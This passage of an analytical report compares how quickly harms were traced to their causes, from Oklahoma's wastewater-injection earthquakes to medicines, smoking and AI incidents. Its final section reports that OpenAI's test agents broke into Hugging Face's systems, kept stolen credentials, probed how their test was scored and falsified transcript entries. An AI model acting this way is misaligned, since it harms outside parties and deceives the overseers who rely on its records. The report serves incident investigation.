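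The meetings with Douglas, Boren and Hamm took place in October and November 2013, so they can explain at most the last year and a half of the delay. Any earlier institutional delay must have come from the agency's own rule of silence, its scientists' honest doubts about injection, or earlier contacts with the industry.

The range would be different for a weaker statement. The OGS needed no further evidence to say in 2010 that oil operations were a possible cause, since its scientists already thought so. It took about two years to acknowledge this even in general terms and more than three and a half to name wastewater disposal, and nearly all of that delay was institutional.

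The table also counts missing data as a scientific problem, which favors the state. Oklahoma could have paid for more seismographs and required better injection records years earlier. Boak's list of state actions includes $200,000 for earthquake projects in 2015 and about $1.4 million in emergency money for the OGS and the regulator in 2016, seven years after the earthquakes began to increase. If better data could have brought the evidence forward by even six months, the institutional share under the 2012 date would rise from 48% to 56%.

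## When did regulators and courts act, and did the earthquakes then fall?

The Oklahoma Corporation Commission (OCC) first restricted a disposal well because of earthquakes in September 2013, 19 months before the state's geologists blamed injection for most of the earthquakes. It did not order large cuts in injection volume until February and March 2016. The number of earthquakes then fell steeply, but injection had already begun to fall after oil prices collapsed, so the orders do not explain the whole decline.

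### Restrictions before the state accepted the cause

The first well that the OCC restricted was in Love County, where earthquakes had damaged homes. The OCC told the operator to cut the well's injection volume by 95%, and the operator then shut the well down, according to E&E News. The case was fairly simple because the earthquakes had begun around a single new well.

The commission then developed a "traffic light" system for permits, an idea from a 2012 National Academy of Sciences report. Staff checked each proposed well against a map of faults and recent earthquakes, and discouraged or refused wells in the riskiest places. A well within three miles of a stressed fault, or within six miles of a swarm or a magnitude 4 earthquake, could get only a six-month permit. Its operator had to monitor for earthquakes and stop injecting every two months to measure the pressure at the bottom of the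 well. By early 2015, eight wells had such permits, 86 applications were waiting for review, and companies had given up on about 25 sites.

In 2014, the Oklahoma Corporation Commission conceded that nobody had established a "direct, definitive link" between oil and gas activity and the earthquakes, but said it was "not waiting for one". The temporary permits let the commission close a well without proving that it had caused any earthquakes. One SandRidge permit required the well to close if an earthquake above a set magnitude struck within three miles. Staff widened the radius to six miles. Shortly afterwards, in February 2015, a magnitude 4.2 earthquake struck five miles away, and the well had to close.

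Older wells were harder to restrict. Oklahoma had about 3,200 active disposal wells, and many had permits with few conditions. New Dominion kept operating wells that seismologists had linked to the Jones and Prague earthquakes. In September 2014 the OCC conditionally approved a new well that could take 50,000 barrels a day. Restrictions on new wells were useful, but they left most of the existing injection in place, and M3+ earthquakes increased from 109 in 2013 to 579 in 2014.

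### From depth to volume

On 25 March 2015 the OCC issued its first order covering hundreds of wells. It gave 92 operators until 18 April to prove that 347 wells did not reach the basement rock (Associated Press, 2015). A well that went too deep needed cement at the bottom, which cost about $100,000. The deadline fell three days before the OGS named injection as the main cause.

The March order let operators keep some wells open if they halved the volume injected. A second order in July removed that option and covered another 211 wells, and by then the areas under scrutiny extended into 21 of the state's 77 counties, according to KGOU. By February 2016 operators had made 224 wells shallower, but they had halved the volume at only 14 wells under the two orders. The main 2015 orders therefore changed where operators injected water more than how much they injected.

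The commission did cut volumes in smaller areas. In August 2015 it told operators of 23 wells north of Oklahoma City to inject 38% less than in 2014 (Oklahoma Corporation Commission, *Oil and Gas Disposal Well Volume Reduction Plan*, 2015). That autumn it responded to new earthquakes town by town, closing a few wells and usually cutting injection at others by 25% to 50%. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reported that these efforts failed to slow the earthquakes.

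On 13 February 2016 a magnitude 5.1 earthquake struck near Fairview in northwestern Oklahoma. Three days later the Oklahoma Corporation Commission (OCC) announced its *Regional Earthquake Response Plan for Western Oklahoma* (2016), which cut wastewater injection across the whole region, including places that had not yet had major earthquakes. The plan reduced volumes in four stages because researchers had warned against sudden changes in pressure. Tim Baker, who ran the OCC's oil and gas division, said staff had already been working on the plan. The OCC's *Regional Earthquake Response Plan for Central Oklahoma* (2016) followed in March.

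| Date | Order or event | Wells | Change required | Years since January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Love County order | 1 | 95% cut; operator then shut it | 4.7 |
| 25 March 2015 | First depth order | 347 | Prove depth, or make the well shallower or halve its volume | 6.2 |
| 21 April 2015 | OGS blames injection | – | – | 6.3 |
| 17 July 2015 | Second depth order | 211 | Prove depth or make the well shallower | 6.5 |
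| 3 August 2015 | Cut north of Oklahoma City | 23 | 38% below 2014 | 6.6 |
| 16 February 2016 | Western plan | 245 | About 40%, or over 500,000 barrels a day, including earlier cuts | 7.1 |
| 7 March 2016 | Central plan | Over 400 | 40% below 2014, or over 300,000 barrels a day below 2015 | 7.2 |
| September 2016 | Pawnee orders | 67 | 32 shut, 35 reduced | 7.7 |

Roughly 700 M3+ earthquakes struck in the ten months between the OGS statement and the western plan. The state had already accepted the cause, so scientific doubt does little to explain this part of the delay. The regulator was short of staff and equipment, and Baker said emergency money from the governor paid for both. Its legal powers may also have been unclear. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *2016 Archived News Releases* lists an April announcement that lawmakers and the governor had clarified its authority over earthquakes.

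### The Pawnee earthquake

The record magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Pawnee on 3 September 2016. The town's mayor said the shaking lasted nearly a minute, and part of an old bank building's facade fell into the street, according to Scientific American's *Record-Tying Oklahoma Quake Triggers Closure of Wastewater Wells*.

This time the OCC acted within days. It used emergency powers the legislature had granted earlier that year to order 37 wells shut, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2016). Those powers did not extend to neighbouring Osage County, where the federal Environmental Protection Agency regulates disposal. The EPA's first order shut 17 wells there, according to KGOU's *EPA Shuts Down 17 Disposal Wells In Osage County After Saturday’s Earthquake* (2016). The two agencies then revised their orders in response to new fault data, enlarging the area they covered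 to 1,116 square miles, as News On 6's *Corporation Commission* (2016) reported. In the end they shut 32 wells and cut the volume at another 35.

In November 2016 a magnitude 5.0 earthquake damaged the historic centre of Cushing. Three of the four earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2009 and 2021 struck that year, after the total number of earthquakes had begun to fall. In March 2017 the OCC permanently capped each Arbuckle disposal well in the affected area at 15,000 barrels a day in the west and 10,000 in the east.

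By 2022 the response was routine. On 31 January that year, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck near Clyde, close to the Kansas border. The same day, the OCC shut seven wells within six miles and limited 15 others to 500 barrels a day.

### Did less injection mean fewer earthquakes?

The number of M3+ earthquakes fell from 901 in 2015 to 29 in 2021. Murray and colleagues report that disposal into the Arbuckle in the affected area fell by more than half. This is good evidence that injection was the cause, because a natural swarm would die out just after injection fell only by coincidence. The same reasoning applied at Rangely, where earthquakes stopped when scientists lowered the pressure. Murray and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Chen and others that found the closest match between injection and earthquakes at a delay of 300 days. With that delay, injection accounted for 91% of the variation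 in the earthquake rate. This figure makes the link look somewhat stronger than it is, because two series that each rise and fall once will match well at some delay.

Falling oil prices make it harder to say how much the regulator achieved. Prices began to fall in mid-2014, and injection peaked in March 2015, almost a year before the western plan, so the OCC's volume orders cannot explain why injection began to fall. Murray and colleagues accept that nobody can separate the effects of the market from those of the orders, but conclude that coordinated action "must have been the impetus" for the decline. That conclusion does not follow, and most of them worked for the agencies that took the action.

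The price collapse matters less to the question of whether injection causes earthquakes, and may even help answer it. World oil prices do not depend on Oklahoma's faults, so a cut in injection caused by low prices avoids the bias that arises when operators inject less because the ground is shaking. Low prices could also have reduced earthquakes by reducing drilling or extraction. But Murray and colleagues found that oil production kept rising over the longer period while Arbuckle disposal fell, which points to disposal rather than extraction.

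Underground pressure responds slowly to cuts in injection. Cornelius Langenbruch, a Stanford geophysicist, said in Live Science's *Scientists Pinpoint How to Calm Oklahoma's Human-Made Quakes* that after a cut the pressure may still be rising, only more slowly. The wastewater can also sink, because water from one of Oklahoma's main oil-bearing formations is about five times as salty as the water already in the Arbuckle, and therefore denser. Pollyea, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *High density oilfield wastewater disposal causes deeper, stronger, and more persistent earthquakes*, found that earthquakes in northern Oklahoma moved downward by about 0.5 kilometres a year during heavy injection and 0.1 kilometres a year after the cuts. In their model, pressure beneath some wells keeps rising for more than ten years after injection falls. Large earthquakes make up a greater share of the total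 at depths of eight kilometres or more, so they may decline more slowly than small ones.

Some of the decline might have happened without cuts in injection. *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term, low-pressure fluid injection* compares several sites and finds that the number of earthquakes per unit of water injected tends to level off whether or not anyone intervenes. It still argues that cuts bring this number down sooner and further.

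### The first 100 days after the March 2015 order

Kresin, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover*, tried to estimate how many earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more the March 2015 order prevented in its first 100 days. They compared regulated counties, defined as those whose centre lay inside the area covered by the order, with the other counties.

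Aftershocks complicate this comparison. An earthquake in an unregulated county can trigger another across the county line, which the researchers call spillover. An earthquake before the order can trigger others after it, which is carryover. In either case, an earthquake in a regulated county may have resulted from conditions that the order did not affect.

Kresin and colleagues therefore modelled the earthquakes as a mixture of two processes, one for unregulated conditions and one for regulated conditions. Each had its own background rate and aftershocks, as in the ETAS model, and each could trigger earthquakes in the other. Nobody can observe which process an earthquake belongs to, so their algorithm first labelled each one by county. It fitted both processes, tried changing some of the labels, kept the more plausible versions and refitted the processes. The researchers compared the result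 with a simpler model that kept the county labels throughout.

| Model | Expected earthquakes without the order | Expected earthquakes with it | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| County labels kept | 946 | 605 | 341 |
| Labels re-estimated | 334 | 453 | −118 |

Taken literally, the second row means the order added 118 earthquakes. The researchers interpret it more cautiously, as a sign that the order prevented few or no earthquakes in the short run. They plot the spread of estimates from simulated data but give no numerical interval, so it is hard to judge how clearly the estimates differ from zero. Dividing the state in other ways did not change the overall result. The two models also disagree about how many earthquakes actually happened with the order in force. Their totals differ by 152, so at least one must miss the true count by 76 or more.

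The study's description of the order also doesn't match the regulator's. Kresin and colleagues describe an instruction on 18 March to reduce volumes, whereas the Oklahoma Corporation Commission lists a check on well depths dated 25 March. Operators had until 18 April to comply, and they spent the rest of the year making 181 wells shallower. The study's 100 days ended in late June. If the earthquakes also lagged injection by about 300 days, the study would have found little effect even if injection had caused all of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the cause, though it is a good reason not to judge a remedy after three months.

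### The 2016 forecast

According to Stanford University, Langenbruch and Zoback forecast in 2016 that the cuts would return M3+ earthquakes to their historic rate in about five years. Their model assumed that the earthquake rate was proportional to the amount of injection above a critical level. If that level were half of peak injection, a 40% cut from the peak would reduce injection from 100 units to 60, and the amount above the critical level from 50 to 10. The earthquake rate would eventually fall by 80%.

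The dispute was about how quickly this would happen. The forecast used a version of Omori's law, a rule for how aftershocks die away:

earthquake rate ∝ 1 / (time since the decline began)^p

Langenbruch and Zoback set p, the exponent that determines how quickly the earthquake rate falls, at 2. In *Comment on “How will induced seismicity in Oklahoma respond to decreased saltwater injection rates?”*, Goebel, Walter and colleagues (2017) thought values of 1.2 to 1.4 were more realistic. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the rate falls to 25% of its previous value if p is 2, but only to 44% if p is 1.2. Goebel and colleagues worried that the forecast understated the risk of further damaging earthquakes.

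In *Response to Comment on “How will induced seismicity in Oklahoma respond…”*, Langenbruch and Zoback (2017) replied that their critics had fitted the slower decline to bursts of aftershocks. They pointed out that the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in the first five months of 2017 was about 75% below the 2015 rate, as they had predicted. For 2017 to 2022, they expected 1.21 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, with a 30% chance of none and a 36% chance of exactly one.

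There were none from 2017 to at least mid-October 2022. That fits the forecast, but such earthquakes are so rare that it would also have fitted many other forecasts. The number of M3+ earthquakes is a better test. In 2021, five years after the forecast, the state had 29, compared with a historic rate of one or two a year. By 2025 it was much closer to that rate, with six in the nine months for which counts appear above. The forecast correctly predicted a decline but expected it to happen faster than it did. The magnitude 5.1 earthquake near Prague in February 2024, more than a year after the forecast period ended, supports the critics' concern that the risk of larger earthquakes would last.

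### What a homeowner had to prove

A homeowner suing for damages had to trace the earthquake to one company's wells and show that the earthquake had caused the damage. Some plaintiffs argued that injection was so dangerous that a company should be liable even if it had been careful. Under that argument, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove the cause.

Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than scientists usually apply. By that standard, it was fairly easy to show that a typical earthquake was not part of the old natural rate. If the rate is R times its former level, the share of earthquakes above the old level is

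(R − 1) / R

In 2011 the earthquake rate was 54 times the baseline, so about 98% of that year's earthquakes were above the number expected at the baseline rate. Any rate more than double the baseline would put that share above 50%. But the share is an average across all earthquakes, including aftershocks, and doesn't show whose well was responsible.

*Earthquakes in the Oilpatch* (Ehrman, 2017) reported that lawsuits were increasing while courts and litigants still struggled with causation. Ehrman notes that one sign of an induced earthquake is that seismic activity returns to its historical level once the suspected operation stops. Someone who sued in 2014 over the Prague earthquake could not use that evidence, because injection in the state was still rising.

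The first important ruling concerned whether the courts could hear such a case. Sandra Ladra, a Prague resident, sued New Dominion and another operator after rock from her chimney fell on her legs during the 2011 earthquake. A trial court dismissed the case, holding that it belonged before the OCC. In June 2015, more than three and a half years after the earthquake, the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Ladra v. New Dominion*. It held that the commission regulates the industry but ordinary courts decide private claims for damages. Ladra still had to prove that the companies' wells had caused the earthquake.

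Courts were less willing than regulators to control injection. In February 2016 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked a federal court to make several companies reduce injection. The judge dismissed the case in April 2017, partly because the OCC was already acting and had more expertise.

Compensation took longer than regulation. In October 2017, nearly six years after the Prague earthquake, lawyers in a damage suit against New Dominion were still taking testimony, including Holland's. Two and a half years earlier, the OGS had accepted wastewater injection as the general cause of the state's earthquakes.

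## Do other widespread harms take as long to trace?

The Oklahoma Geological Survey took 6.3 years to blame injection for most of the state's earthquakes. Investigators near Dallas, in central Arkansas and in southern Kansas named a cause for the earthquakes there in under two years. Outside geology the delays are often longer. Harmful medicines typically stayed on the market for about six years after the first report of a reaction, and scientists took decades to trace the rise in lung cancer to smoking.

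### One well and a sudden start

Youngstown, Ohio, had no recorded earthquakes before 2011. A company began injecting wastewater into a new well there, Northstar 1, on 29 December 2010, and a tiny earthquake followed 13 days later. Residents first felt one on 17 March. The regional network had recorded nine by late November, but its nearest station was about 60 kilometres away, so the mapped locations could be off by nearly three kilometres. On 1 December, at the state's request, Columbia University scientists set up four portable seismographs. With these, they located a magnitude 2.7 earthquake that struck on 24 December about 800 metres from the well. Six days later the state asked the operator to stop injecting. The largest earthquake, of magnitude 3.9, struck the next day.

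The Columbia seismologist Kim (2013) concluded in *Induced seismicity associated with fluid injection into a deep well* that injection had caused the earthquakes. Northstar 1 was the only deep injection well operating in the area, and its operator logged volume and pressure every day. Pumping stopped for holidays and maintenance, which gave Kim a rough version of the Rangely experiment. Of 24 dips in pressure, 18 fell within seismically quiet spells of four days or more. The 29 quiet spells covered at least 116 days of the year, so some dips would have fallen within them by chance. But if the spells were not much longer than four days, 18 is well above the number expected by chance.

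At Dallas–Fort Worth Airport, injection began on 12 September 2008 and earthquakes began on 30 October. Until then, nobody had reported feeling a local earthquake in the two surrounding counties since they were settled in about 1850. Seismologists from Southern Methodist University (SMU) borrowed six seismographs and traced the earthquakes to a spot about 200 metres from the well. In *The Dallas–Fort Worth Earthquake Sequence*, Frohlich, Hayward and colleagues then applied a 1993 checklist of seven yes-or-no questions. The questions include whether the earthquakes are the first of their kind in the region and whether they lie within five kilometres of a well. Five answers were yes. The other two questions concerned fluid pressure at depth, which nobody had measured.

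SMU announced in March 2010 that the well was a "plausible cause", but injection had already ended in August 2009 (Frohlich, Glidewell and colleagues, 2011). The checklist works best for a new well with earthquakes right beside it. The large Oklahoma City wells that a computer model later linked to the Jones swarm would have failed its distance test.

### Arkansas prepared for one swarm and ignored another

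Central Arkansas had a history of natural earthquake swarms, so new earthquakes there were less obviously suspicious, but the state had started measuring early. In 2008 a company wanted to inject wastewater close to the site of the 1982 Enola swarm, and seismologists warned the Arkansas Oil and Gas Commission of the danger. The commission made the company buy $25 million of liability insurance and run its own seismic network. *History and Regulatory Response to Induced Seismicity in Arkansas* (Ausbrooks, Kopper and Horton, 2019) reports that the network recorded eight months of background activity before injection began in May 2009.

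In the summer of 2010, state geologists and University of Memphis researchers heard about plans for two more wells near Guy and Greenbrier, suspected that earthquakes might follow, and installed seismometers. A swarm began late that summer. In December the commission banned new disposal wells in the area and made the operators of seven existing ones report their injection hourly. After a magnitude 4.7 earthquake at the end of February 2011, operators of the three closest wells agreed to stop, and the commission made the shutdown mandatory on 4 March. The number of earthquakes above magnitude 1 fell from 724 in 2011 to eight in 2012. Horton's paper attributing the swarm to injection came out in 2012, after the wells had closed.

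If the count starts in October 2009, when a smaller cluster of earthquakes began near Greenbrier, the first restriction took 14 months instead of about four.

The same state had been much slower in the 1980s. Brine companies began injecting large volumes of wastewater near El Dorado, in southern Arkansas, in 1983. The area had been seismically quiet, but it had 12 earthquakes by 1989, four of which people felt. A paper suggested a possible link in 1991, and regulators never responded. An answer can therefore be slow to come even when injection starts suddenly in a quiet area. Twelve wells stood in the fault zone, and with so few earthquakes, officials had little reason to hurry.

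### Kansas acted without identifying the wells

Southern Kansas had far more wells than any of these places. *Informational Update on Induced Seismicity in Kansas* (Hoffman, 2016) lists 270 injection wells in Harper and Sumner counties in 2014. Operators in Harper County injected 9.7 million barrels in 2010 and 109 million in 2014. The two counties recorded only one earthquake, of magnitude 2, between 1973 and 2012, according to *Earthquakes follow wastewater disposal patterns in southern Kansas* (2018). Two more came in September 2013. By late July 2014 there had been 14 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or greater, but *Is the Recent Increase in Seismicity in Southern Kansas Natural?* (Rubinstein, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2014) still called the link to oil and gas "potential".

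The Kansas governor set up a task force in January 2014. A year later, state officials said for the first time that wastewater disposal was the likely cause of the earthquakes (Lawrence Journal-World, *Kansas quakes likely caused by disposal of saltwater*, 2015). Rex Buchanan of the Kansas Geological Survey was more cautious that month, telling legislators that the cause was hard to determine with so few instruments (Buchanan, 2015).

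On 19 March 2015 the Kansas Corporation Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, ordered cuts in wastewater injection across whole areas because "individual earthquakes cannot be linked to individual injection wells", according to E&E News. In five areas with clusters of earthquakes, 23 large wells had to reduce injection in three steps to 8,000 barrels a day within 100 days. Six days after the Kansas order, Oklahoma issued its first order covering hundreds of wells, which was mainly about well depth. A Kansas state scientist did not call the earthquakes and disposal "definitely linked" until August, according to the news story *Geologist*.

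Limiting injection across whole areas made physical sense. Rubinstein, Ellsworth and Dougherty (2018), in *The 2013–2016 induced earthquakes in Harper and Sumner Counties, southern Kansas*, found earthquakes more than 10 kilometres from any large well, which pointed to the combined effect of injection across the region. But the areas were too small. Between April to December 2014 and the same months of 2015, disposal fell by 47% inside them but rose by 13% in the surrounding area, for a net cut of only 12%. The regulator's staff then saw fewer earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more inside the areas and more small ones outside, so the regulator extended the limits in August 2016, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission's *Induced Seismicity*.

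Kansas also had an advantage because researchers had already published their findings on Youngstown, Guy–Greenbrier and Prague when its earthquakes began. The delay in Kansas would probably have been longer if its earthquakes had come first.

### Groningen knew the cause for 21 years

The earthquakes in Groningen, a province in the north of the Netherlands, come from taking gas out of the ground rather than putting water in. *Rise and reduction of induced earthquakes in the Groningen gas field, 1991–2018* (Vlek, 2019) analyses more than 320 earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or greater. An advisory committee linked Groningen's earthquakes to gas extraction in 1993, according to *Dutch State, oil companies focused on money, not Groningen residents* (NL Times, 2023). That was about two years after the start of the period Vlek covers, and there were few other possible causes because a single gas field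 lay under the affected area.

Ministers did not agree to reduce production until 2014, when they lowered it from 53 billion to 42 billion cubic metres a year. In 2018 the government decided to end extraction by 2030. DutchNews.nl's *MPs back calls for a parliamentary inquiry into Groningen gas debacle* (2019) reports both decisions. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the delay on money, finding that the state, Shell and ExxonMobil had profited so much from the field that they hardly considered residents (Dutch House of Representatives, *Interests of the people of Groningen structurally ignored during gas extraction*, 2023). Nearly all of the delay in Groningen came after the cause was accepted, whereas most of Oklahoma's came before the state accepted it.

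### How long harmful medicines stay on the market

Medicines offer a much larger sample. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and journals for drugs that companies or regulators had taken off the market over suspected harm. For each drug, they found the year the reaction was first reported in print and the year the drug was first withdrawn in any country. The median interval was six years, and the middle half of the intervals ranged from one to 15 years.

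The interval for drugs ends with an action, not a judgement about cause, so it is closer to the time Oklahoma took to restrict wells than to its attribution lag. Oklahoma took 4.7 years to restrict one well and 7.1 to order cuts across a region, which puts it near the middle of the range for drugs. The starting points also differ, since a first case report may describe a single patient, whereas the Oklahoma interval starts with a clear rise in the number of earthquakes.

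It is less certain whether the delay for drugs has shortened. For drugs launched after 1960, the median delay was three years, and the middle half took between zero and eight. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent downward trend within that group, but they report that from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. Part of any improvement is an artefact, because their list ends in 2013 and a drug launched in 2005 could be on it only if its delay was eight years or less. A more recent study, *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, cites a median of about one year, but it counts from the first report that pointed towards withdrawal, which may come well after the first report of any kind.

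Regulators and companies usually acted without waiting for strong evidence. In 71% of the withdrawals the best evidence was case reports, and only 7% were supported by a randomised trial or a systematic review. Even deaths did not always lead to a quick withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), by the same team, covers 95 drugs withdrawn over deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. The average delay was four years when patients had died at normal doses and 13 years when they had died of overdoses, perhaps because an overdose can be blamed on the patient. The longest delay was for phenobarbital, a sedative, which Sweden withdrew in 1985 after a first reported death in 1929.

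### Smoking and lung cancer

Lung cancer is harder to trace than most drug reactions because it usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from it rose about fifteenfold, from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Oklahoma's earthquake count rose by a similar factor in one year. Doctors could attribute some of the increase in cancer deaths to better diagnosis, and people also suspected exhaust fumes and road tar. Most British men smoked, so there were few male non-smokers to compare them with.

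In 1950, 28 years after the start of the series, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients with other hospital patients and concluded that smoking was an important cause. In 1957 the government's Medical Research Council attributed a major part of the increase to smoking, and in 1965 Britain banned cigarette advertising on television. The 1922 starting date, like January 2009 for Oklahoma, was chosen with hindsight, but starting ten years later would still leave a lag of 18 years.

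### What goes with a short lag

The table gives each lag in years, measured from the first excess. For earthquakes, the second column gives the number of wells or fields that investigators had to consider.

| Case | Possible sources | First excess | First public attribution | First restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngstown | 1 well | March 2011 | July 2013 at the latest (2.3) | December 2011 (0.8) |
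| Guy–Greenbrier | 7 wells | Late summer 2010 | 2012 (about 1.5) | December 2010 (0.3) |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 2 wells at the airport | October 2008 | March 2010 (1.4) | None found; injection ended August 2009 |
| Southern Kansas | About 270 wells | September 2013 | January 2015 (1.3) | March 2015 (1.5) |
| Groningen | 1 gas field | 1991 | 1993 (2) | 2014 (23) |
| El Dorado | 12 wells | 1983 | 1991, as a possibility (8) | None |
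| Oklahoma | About 3,200 wells | January 2009 | April 2015 (6.3) | September 2013, one well (4.7); February 2016, region (7.1) |
| 462 medicines | 1 drug each | First reported reaction | – | Withdrawal (median 6) |
| Smoking, Britain | Many brands, one habit | 1922 | 1950 (28) | 1965 (43) |

The quick cases tended to share six features:

- The harm had been rare.
- It increased by a large factor.
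- There were few possible sources.
- The harm followed exposure within weeks or months.
- Someone recorded the exposure in detail.
- Investigators independent of the suspected industry could collect their own data.

Oklahoma had the first two in 2009 but largely lacked the rest. Its operators reported monthly volumes, while Youngstown had daily records and Arkansas later required hourly ones. Its state scientists were also less independent of the oil industry. Researchers could still work with companies and remain independent, as the Dallas team did when Chesapeake Energy gave it the injection rates for the airport well.

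There are too few cases to tell how much each feature matters, especially as the features tend to occur together. None of them seems indispensable, since the earthquakes were traced quickly in Kansas despite its hundreds of wells and in central Arkansas despite its natural swarms. Tracing the cause quickly did not guarantee a quick restriction, as Groningen shows, while regulators in Youngstown and Arkansas acted before any published paper had settled the cause.

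### The harms that nobody traced

The table makes tracing look faster than it is because it includes only harms that somebody eventually linked to a suspected cause. Suppose 100 harms begin in the same year. Investigators trace 40 after five years and another 30 after 30 years, and never trace the rest. After 40 years, the median lag is five years for the 70 traced harms but 30 years for all 100.

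Onakpoya and colleagues cite a follow-up of 63 suspected drug reactions that five medical journals had described in case reports in 1997. Researchers never studied 52 of them in further detail. Some of those suspicions were surely wrong, and some of the 462 withdrawals may have been mistakes too, since a regulator that acts quickly on a few case reports can blame the wrong drug.

Earthquakes can also go unexplained for decades. In 1989, small earthquakes close to several disposal wells near Palco, Kansas, did minor damage. *Induced Seismicity* (Buchanan, Newell and colleagues, 2014) still lists them only as possibly induced. In Oklahoma, it took 63 years to find that oil production had probably induced the El Reno earthquake.

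## Which AI harms can be traced quickly, and which cannot?

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer.) Ten days later, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. Investigators could work this fast because both companies had kept detailed records, which few other AI harms leave behind.

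### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI to analyse the log and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It concluded that autonomous agents were responsible but could not tell which model they ran on.

OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know that the agents had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert on 19 July led staff to find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its records showed the name of an OpenAI server and the same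 account with the outside service. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely link on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

The attribution lag was ten days, from the first compromise on 11 July to the public statement on 21 July. Because this was a specific attribution, the closest comparison in Oklahoma is the Prague earthquake, for which seismologists took 1.4 years to publish a case against particular wells.

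OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity on its internal network to agents taking the same kind of test, and the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. They took it offline and made some fixes, and testing resumed on 7 July. As at Groningen, people knew the source of the problem but did too little to prevent further harm.

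Explaining the agents' behaviour took longer than identifying them. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The transcripts included the models' written reasoning, so the investigators could look for motives directly. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

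Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases that METR found were small and obvious. There was too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These investigating agents made errors that nobody noticed for some time. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version. These problems weaken the account of why the attacking agents acted as they did, but they hardly affect the conclusion about whose agents they were, which rests on records from both the victim and the company responsible.

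### Harms that never become incidents

If a student writes poorly after relying on a chatbot for two years, it is hard to tell whether they would have written poorly anyway. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examines more than 200 AI incidents but leaves out harms of this sort because they rarely occur as separate events. Its examples include over-reliance on AI in education and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

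Hoffmann's cases came from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, mainly of news reports, about events in which an AI system is alleged to have caused, or nearly caused, harm. A harm therefore enters the database only after somebody has blamed AI for it. The USGS earthquake catalogue, by contrast, includes every earthquake above a certain size, whatever its cause, so it could show an increase before anyone had a theory about why. To detect a rise in a harm that nobody has yet connected with AI, researchers need general records such as death certificates or employment figures, which do not usually show who used a chatbot.

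Even when AI is clearly involved, most cases may never reach a database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six steps on the way:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. A record of it survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

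If 90% of cases pass each step, 53% end up in the database, but if only half pass each step, fewer than 2% do. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is likely to pass every step. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. In their example, no single person can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone describes the pattern.

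It is also unclear what to count. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask how to count an incident when one model's harm is spread across many people. The answer can greatly change the total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for Americans who had lost money to investment scams using AI-generated media in 2025 and found 21 matching entries. The estimated number of victims in those entries ranged from 23 to 970,166.

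### Four AI harms compared

The table compares AI harms on the six features that tended to go with short lags for earthquakes, medicines and smoking. The entries are judgements. "Wrongful automated decisions" refers mainly to arrests that follow a mistaken facial-recognition match.

| Feature | Agent's break-in | Wrongful automated decisions | Psychological harm | Loss of skill or work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
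| Harm was rare before | Yes, for agents acting without a human attacker | No, police made wrongful arrests before | No | No |
| Large increase | Yes, from almost none | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Few possible sources | Yes, once the records matched | Often one police force and one system | No, illness, family and work also matter | No, schooling and the economy also matter |
| Short delay after exposure | Days | Often short | Perhaps months | Perhaps years |
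| Detailed record of exposure | Yes, at both companies | Patchy | Yes, but companies hold it | Use yes, skill rarely |
| Independent investigators can collect data | By invitation | Partly, through court cases | Rarely | For jobs yes, for skill with difficulty |

The break-in has nearly every feature that makes a harm quick to trace. Loss of skill has almost none of them and may well be the slowest of these harms to trace, because few people test the same skill regularly before and after they start using AI. Loss of work is easier to detect because governments already publish employment figures, but it has many other possible causes.

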